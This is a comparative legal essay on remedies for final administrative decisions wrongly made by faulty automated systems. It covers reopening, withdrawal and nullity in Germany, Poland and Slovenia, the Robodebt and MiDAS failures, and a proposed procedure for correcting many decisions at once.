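Even a careful reviewer sees only the cases that somebody brings in time. Suppose Ms Novak did not appeal by the 20 March deadline, and on 12 May the office tells her that its system counted her leave payment as salary. The refusal is wrong but final, so she needs an extraordinary remedy. Legislators wrote most of these remedies with human mistakes in mind.

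### Why the law protects final decisions

The limits on extraordinary remedies protect legal certainty. Kovač adds that unlimited remedies can encourage authorities to decide irresponsibly, presumably because they could always change the decision later.

Legal certainty benefits people who later acquire rights from a decision, such as the new owner of a building. IR Global's *Significant Change in Polish Administrative Procedure* describes a Polish authority declaring a building permit invalid 30 years after construction, when the building had a new owner. According to KG Legal's *Amendment to the Code of Administrative Procedure*, the code used to set no time limit for invalidating decisions that grossly violated the law. Mondaq's *Constitutional Tribunal* (2015) reports that in May 2015 the Polish Constitutional Tribunal objected to the lack of a limit for old decisions from which somebody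 had acquired a right or an expectation. Parliament responded by barring authorities from declaring any decision invalid more than ten years after it was served, a rule in force since 16 September 2021, as Schoenherr's *Crucial Amendment to the Polish Code of Administrative Proceedings* explains.

The new limit goes further than the Tribunal's reasoning, because it also protects old refusals from correction. Hardly anyone relies on the refusal of a housing allowance the way a homeowner relies on a building permit. Correcting the refusal costs public money but takes nothing from anyone who trusted the decision. German law therefore makes it much easier to withdraw a refusal than a grant. An authority that discovers a fault in its system should likewise sort the affected decisions by whether the person gained or lost from the error.

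### Grounds, time limits and competent bodies

The table lists the grounds that come closest to a software fault. All three countries have others, for example for forged documents.

| Remedy | Closest grounds | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reopening** | | | |
| Germany, section 51 of the Administrative Procedure Act | New evidence, or a later change of facts or law in the person's favour | Three months after learning of the ground | The authority now competent for the case |
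| Poland, Article 145 of the code | Relevant facts or evidence that existed at the time but were unknown to the authority | One month for the party; usually no annulment after five years | The authority that decided last, or a higher one if that authority's own conduct is the reason |
| Slovenia, Article 260 of the Act | New facts or evidence; a decision by an official without the power to issue it | One month for the party; normally no reopening after three years | The authority that issued the final decision |
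| **Annulment or withdrawal** | | | |
| Germany, section 44 of Book X of the Social Code (benefits) | Wrong law or wrong facts led to the refusal of a benefit | None for the withdrawal; back payments cover up to four years | The authority now competent for the case |
| Poland, Article 154 | Nobody acquired a right from the decision, and the public interest or the party's legitimate interest favours a change | None | The authority that issued the decision |
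| Slovenia, supervisory right | Manifest breach of substantive law | One year | The higher or supervising authority |
| **Nullity or invalidity** | | | |
| Germany, section 44 of the Administrative Procedure Act | An especially grave and apparent defect | None | The authority, at any time |
| Poland, Article 156 | No legal basis, or a gross breach of law | Ten years | Usually the higher authority |
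| Slovenia, Article 279 | Six grounds, such as coercion or a decision that nobody can carry out | None | The issuing or supervising authority |

Reopening generally returns the case to the authority that decided it. In Poland, however, if the authority's own conduct gave rise to the reopening, the higher authority decides whether to reopen and names the authority that will conduct the new procedure. This exception is useful for automated decisions because running a faulty program is arguably conduct of this kind. An applicant should say so in the request.

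A Polish declaration of invalidity and the Slovenian supervisory right normally move the case to a higher authority. In Germany, the case may move to a different local office. Under Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *§ 44 SGB X Rücknahme eines rechtswidrigen nicht begünstigenden Verwaltungsakts* (2018), the federal employment agency's guidance for its staff, the local agency responsible at the time of the request decides it and may not pass it back to the agency that issued the decision. Someone who has moved house therefore gets a different office, although both may well use the same software.

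### Whether a fault in the system is new evidence

Suppose an audit in October finds that the housing office's system treats leave payments as salary. Under Polish law, new evidence can justify reopening a case only if it already existed on the day of the decision. The audit report was written later, so it doesn't qualify, but the authority can use it to identify which files to check. Ms Novak's payslip did exist that day, as did the fact that the payment was a one-off, so the authority can reopen her case on the basis of the payslip.

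This works less well if the payslip was already in the file and the program ignored it. Ms Novak can argue that nobody at the office knew what was in it, but a court may reply that an authority is expected to know its own files.

Outdated registers produce clearer cases. In *Automated Decision-Making in the Electoral Process*, Péter-Delbó describes what can happen when Hungarians register a new address at a government office and then immediately apply online to vote elsewhere. The election system typically receives address updates only every 24 hours, so it may decide based on the old address. In Polish terms, the new address is a new fact because it existed at the time but the system did not have it.

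When the program applies a wrong rule, the error is one of law rather than fact, so the person needs a remedy for legal errors. These remedies usually require an obvious breach. If the housing statute refers to "regular monthly income", a rule that counts one-off payments plainly contradicts it. If the statute just says "income", either counting or excluding those payments is defensible, so the breach is neither gross nor manifest.

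Péter-Delbó gives an example of the second type. Before the 2024 municipal elections, the Hungarian election software checked whether voters asking to vote in another district had a temporary address there on the thirtieth day before the election. A Budapest court held that a permanent address on that day was enough, and the election office had the program changed. The old version had therefore given the voters it refused a wrong decision. But the breach would have been hard to call manifest, because a court first had to establish the correct reading.

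Another possible fault is that no official took part in a decision that the law reserves for officials. Slovenia allows a decision to be reopened if an official without the necessary power issued it. This wording fits a program awkwardly because a program is not an official, but the reason for the rule applies even more strongly. In German benefits law, this fault alone would probably not be enough to correct a final decision. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit's guidance excludes purely formal defects, such as a failure to hear the person, unless the person also lost a benefit they were entitled to.

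A high error rate is not a ground for reopening an individual case in any of the three countries. If 5% of a system's decisions are wrong, an applicant still has to show that hers is one of them. But the error rate should prompt the authority to look for the wrong decisions.

### The German duty to withdraw a wrong refusal

Most of these distinctions do not matter under Section 44 of Book X. If an authority applied the law incorrectly or relied on facts that prove to be wrong, and somebody did not receive a social benefit as a result, the authority must withdraw the refusal, even if it became final long ago. It makes no difference whether an official, a rule or a learned pattern caused the error. The duty to correct the decision retroactively does not apply if the person deliberately gave false information.

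The person does not need to know the right legal term either. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit tells its staff to treat a late objection also as a request for review under section 44. The request must still indicate why a review is needed. On 13 February 2014, the Federal Social Court ruled on a request to review every decision on a claimant's benefits, in a case published by DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers. It held that an authority may decline to examine the substance if it cannot tell why it should review a decision. One sentence saying that a leave payment was miscounted would be enough.

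Back payments go back up to four years from the start of the year in which the person applies. If Ms Novak lived in Germany and asked in May 2030 for a review of a refusal from March 2025, the office would pay her from 1 January 2026. Assuming she had been entitled throughout, she would lose ten months of allowance, or 3,000 euros. The limit restricts payment but does not generally excuse the authority from reviewing older decisions, according to a 1999 Federal Administrative Court ruling reported in DGUV's *Sachliche Überprüfung von Sozialleistungsbescheiden*.

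People who have to pay money back may be less well protected. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit applies section 44 to repayment demands by analogy, without the four-year limit. VG Würzburg's *Anforderung an die Rücknahme eines unanfechtbaren rechtswidrigen nicht begünstigenden Verwaltungsakts bei Wohngeldbescheiden* (2024), a ruling on housing benefit, instead applies the weaker second paragraph of the section. Under that paragraph, the authority must withdraw a wrong decision for the future but has discretion over the past. A faulty system's order to repay 3,600 euros concerns only the past, so the authority would have discretion over whether to withdraw it.

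There is also an exception for unemployment insurance, which matters when a system applies one legal reading nationwide. If the Federal Social Court consistently interprets a provision differently from the agency, the agency corrects final decisions only for the period after that case law was established. A program could therefore apply a wrong interpretation for years, and most of the people affected would get no back payment for those years unless they had challenged their decisions in time.

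The guidance requires staff to correct an unlawful refusal, even if no one has asked them to, when they recognise the error in a specific case, for example through an audit. It does not require them to check old decisions regularly. A system fault falls between these situations because the agency knows that many decisions are wrong but not yet which ones. If a database search can identify them, the agency should not be able to avoid its duty to correct them by not running the search.

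### Nullity of decisions issued by AI

A void decision has no legal effect, and the usual deadlines for challenging it do not apply. Legislators therefore make decisions void only for extreme defects. In Germany, the defect must be both especially serious and apparent once all the circumstances are considered. The wrong label on Ms Novak's payment hardly meets that standard, and it fits none of Slovenia's six grounds. Poland's remedy is broader because it covers gross breaches of law, although such a decision remains in force until an authority declares it invalid.

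Slovak statutes have no general rules on nullity, so courts and legal scholars have developed the doctrine. *Responsibility for Null and Void Decisions Made by Artificial Intelligence* (Franc Kupcová, 2025) proposes grounds for treating AI decisions as null, including false, incomplete or outdated input data, use of the wrong legal rule, an opaque algorithm, a lack of human verification, and failure to register a high-risk system in the EU's database. These are suggestions for future legislation, and Franc Kupcová calls the construct hypothetical because the AI Act does not provide for the nullity of decisions.

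Her list would make Ms Novak's refusal void, but it would also do serious harm. A missing registration affects every decision a system has issued. If the system decided 100,000 applications and got 95,000 right, the correct grants would be void too, and tenants would have no legal basis for allowances they had already spent on rent. Outdated data is a common error that appeals and reopening can correct.

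Franc Kupcová prefers what she calls indirect nullity, which gives the authority a short period to cure the defect. She has in mind faults that a simple change to the algorithm would remove. This is a better idea, but changing the algorithm only improves later decisions, and the authority would still have to replace the old ones. The period should also start when someone discovers the fault, because otherwise it may end before anyone notices.

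She is right that the public authority operating the system should answer for such decisions, including for compensation, because the system cannot be liable. She also warns that the person affected and the reviewing authority may both be unable to prove a defect if the system's data and versions are no longer available. An authority should therefore keep these records for at least as long as someone can ask it to correct a final decision.

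### What Ms Novak can do in May

Ms Novak should first check whether the refusal is really final. If the office never served it properly, the 15 days have not started. If she missed the deadline for a good reason, such as a stay in hospital, she can ask the office to reinstate it, but only within eight days after the obstacle ends.

She should also apply again straight away. The leave payment no longer affects her current income, so a new application should get her 300 euros a month from then on. It will not recover the money for the months since March.

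For those, reopening is her best option. The payslip existed in March and the office had not seen it. But she could have sent it in herself, and Slovenian law expects a party who relies on new evidence to show that she was unable to use it earlier through no fault of her own. She can reply that the office never asked her about the payment and that the refusal did not mention it. This argument is reasonable but might fail, because she could have submitted the payslip with an appeal in March. She has one month from learning of the error on 12 May, so she should file by 12 June and not wait for a full explanation of the software.

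She can also ask the ministry to use its supervisory right. If the statute clearly excludes one-off payments, the refusal is a manifest breach of substantive law. The advantage of this route is that the ministry is a different decision-maker, but an abrogation on this ground takes effect only for the future, so it would give her little more than a new application would.

Under the Polish rule on new evidence, it does not matter whether Ms Novak was at fault. But the one-month deadline runs from the day the party learned of the circumstance, and she always knew what the payment was for, so the authority could treat her request as late. In Germany, a letter sent in May would be enough, and the authority would owe her the money for the missing months.

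Her position in Slovenia improves considerably if the office reopens the case on its own initiative. It then no longer matters whether she should have sent the new evidence sooner, only whether it could have changed the result.

### Why individual appeals leave most errors in place

Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and 5% of them are wrong, which affects 5,000 people. If a tenth of these people appeal, reviewers see 500 wrong decisions. If they correct 80% of those, or 400, the other 4,600 wrong decisions stand.

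| Out of 5,000 wrong decisions | Corrected | Still standing |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth appeal, reviewers correct 80% | 400 | 4,600 |
| A tenth appeal, reviewers correct all | 500 | 4,500 |
| A fifth appeal, reviewers correct 80% | 800 | 4,200 |
| The authority finds 90% itself, reviewers correct 80% | 3,600 | 1,400 |

Perfect reviewers would help only another 100 people. Finding the affected cases helps thousands, even if the reviewers are no better than before.

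Successful appeals can hide a fault in the system. Each of the 400 people receives a new decision and has no reason to complain further. If forty officials handle these appeals, each sees ten cases about leave payments and may regard them as unrelated errors. The ministry should therefore record the cause of every reversal, and someone should read all the records together.

### Robodebt

In Australia, tribunal members identified the fault, but the agency, then called the Department of Human Services, kept using the method. The department began to pilot what became known as Robodebt in 2015 and moved it online in 2016. The scheme averaged annual income figures from the tax office.

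A student might earn 13,000 dollars between July and December and then live on benefits from January to June. Averaging would give her an income of 500 dollars in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she would appear to have hidden earnings while on benefits even though she had reported everything correctly. The agency asked people in this position to prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old, and raised a debt if they could not.

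On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, set aside one of these debts. He held that averaged income did not prove that a person owed anything, and that the agency could not leave the person to disprove the debt. He and other members reached the same conclusion in further cases that year. The agency accepted the results for the people who had appealed but kept averaging everyone else's income.

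The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported on 7 July 2023, found serious failures in how the responsible departments dealt with these rulings. The departments neither appealed against decisions that rejected averaging nor changed the scheme to comply with them. An appeal would have taken the question to the tribunal's upper level, which published its decisions. The first level generally did not publish social security decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt had no way of knowing the tribunal had already rejected the method.

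Court cases could end in a similar way. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the agency reduced it to zero before the court could rule on averaging. On 19 November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. It conceded that such a debt was unlawful only in a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, in a court order of 27 November, more than two and a half years after Carney's first decision.

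When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in June 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about 1.76 billion dollars, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about 751 million dollars from 381,000 of them. The independent reviewers had done their job in the appeals they heard, but nobody had a duty to apply their conclusion to the other cases.

The Royal Commission recommended publishing first-level social security decisions that contain significant legal conclusions. It also wanted the government to bring back the Administrative Review Council, which had monitored the review system as a whole. Publication helps lawyers and advice services notice a pattern of errors, but it does less for people who pay a false debt without asking anyone about it. The agency itself therefore also needs a duty to act on such patterns.

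### Michigan's MiDAS system

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the system issued about 40,000 fraud findings without human involvement. The agency later reviewed them and found that about 85% were wrong. Staff had taken some part in about 22,600 other findings, of which about 44% were wrong.

Many of the people affected never had a realistic chance to appeal. MiDAS sent questions to online accounts that former claimants no longer checked and treated a failure to reply as a sign of fraud. Some learned of the fraud finding only when the state took their wages or tax refunds, after the appeal period had ended. The later review, which followed a lawsuit, could reverse roughly 44,000 findings because it covered people who had never appealed.

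Like Robodebt, MiDAS used fixed rules rather than a learning system, which made it easier to search for the cases a faulty rule had affected.

### A procedure for correcting many decisions

Once an appeal, an audit or a complaint suggests a systemic fault, the authority should stop the system from deciding the affected type of case and suspend debt collection and enforcement based on earlier decisions. Before anyone repairs the system, a technician must archive the version in use and the data it read.

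The authority then has to identify the affected cases, and it should define the group broadly. In Ms Novak's example, a search for "leave payment" would find nothing, because the register lists these payments as salary. A better search would look for a single payment from an employer the applicant no longer worked for. It should cover people who never appealed, who withdrew their appeals or whose appeals failed. Some of those appeals may have failed because the reviewers relied on the same register.

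The authority should reopen these cases without waiting for applications. If it only invites 5,000 people to apply, many of them will not reply, which is the same weakness the appeal system has. If the authority needs a document, it should first try to get it from the employer or another authority. It should also send people a letter explaining the error and the new decision, and they need a right to appeal that decision.

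Reopening a final decision requires a legal basis, which can be hard to find. Hungary's National Election Office had none until February 2025. According to Péter-Delbó, who heads a department there, the office discovered several automated decisions without a proper legal foundation. Its president withdrew them under the general principle that elections must be clean, but a Budapest court did not accept this in every case. The president may now change or revoke a flawed automated decision, but only once and within 15 days after it is communicated.

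The office issued almost 1.1 million automated decisions in the first year, or about 3,000 a day. The new power covers only the last 15 days, so at any given time the president can correct roughly the last 45,000 decisions. If a fault is discovered after two months, the president can no longer correct many of the decisions it affected. The short limit makes sense for elections, because a corrected entry is of no use after polling day. For benefits, a legislature should let the period run from the discovery of the fault and should not limit the correction of refusals to 15 days.

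The search will also find grants that were wrongly made. An authority should not automatically demand this money back, because the recipients may have spent it in good faith. German law generally protects such recipients unless they obtained the grant by deception, gave substantially incorrect information or should clearly have known that it was wrong. The authority can correct future payments and review past ones case by case.

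People from outside the unit that bought or ran the system should decide the reopened cases. The law may leave the power to reopen with the original authority, but the authority can assign the work to another department or borrow officials from elsewhere. Somebody outside the unit should also approve the definition of the affected group. Otherwise, a manager who fears the cost could reduce 5,000 cases to 500 by choosing a narrow search term.

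Finally, the authority has to trace the consequences of each wrong decision, because other decisions that relied on it may also need correcting. A refusal may have led another office to stop a different benefit, and a debt the person never owed may have led to penalties and interest.

### Software for finding cases and for deciding them

An authority cannot read 100,000 files quickly, so it will need software to find the affected ones. Suppose a search selects 8,000 files, including 4,500 of the 5,000 wrong decisions. If each file takes half an hour to check, officials will need 4,000 hours. Checking the 3,500 correct decisions takes 1,750 of those hours but does not harm any applicant.

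The 500 wrong decisions that the search missed are more serious. Officials can estimate their number by checking a random sample of the 92,000 files the search did not select. If they find five wrong decisions among 1,000 files, the 92,000 probably contain about 460, although a count this small gives only a rough estimate. They should then look for what the five have in common and use it to improve the search.

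For a learning system, the authority can run a different program on the old files and examine every case where the results differ. This misses errors that both programs make, so the random sample is even more important.

Letting software decide the reopened cases is riskier, because the authority has just discovered that it failed to notice a fault in its previous program. An official should make any decision that confirms a refusal or demands money. Decisions that give people what they are owed need less caution. For instance, if a debt is based only on averaged income, software can cancel it without assessing the person's circumstances, provided the law allows an automated decision.

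If 3,000 of the 8,000 files already contain a payslip that clearly shows a one-off payment, the housing office could use software to recalculate the income in those files, grant the allowance where the result is below the limit, and send the rest to an official. Officials would check 300 of these 3,000 files, which would take 150 hours, and decide the other 5,000 themselves in 2,500 hours. This would save 1,350 hours compared with checking every file by hand.
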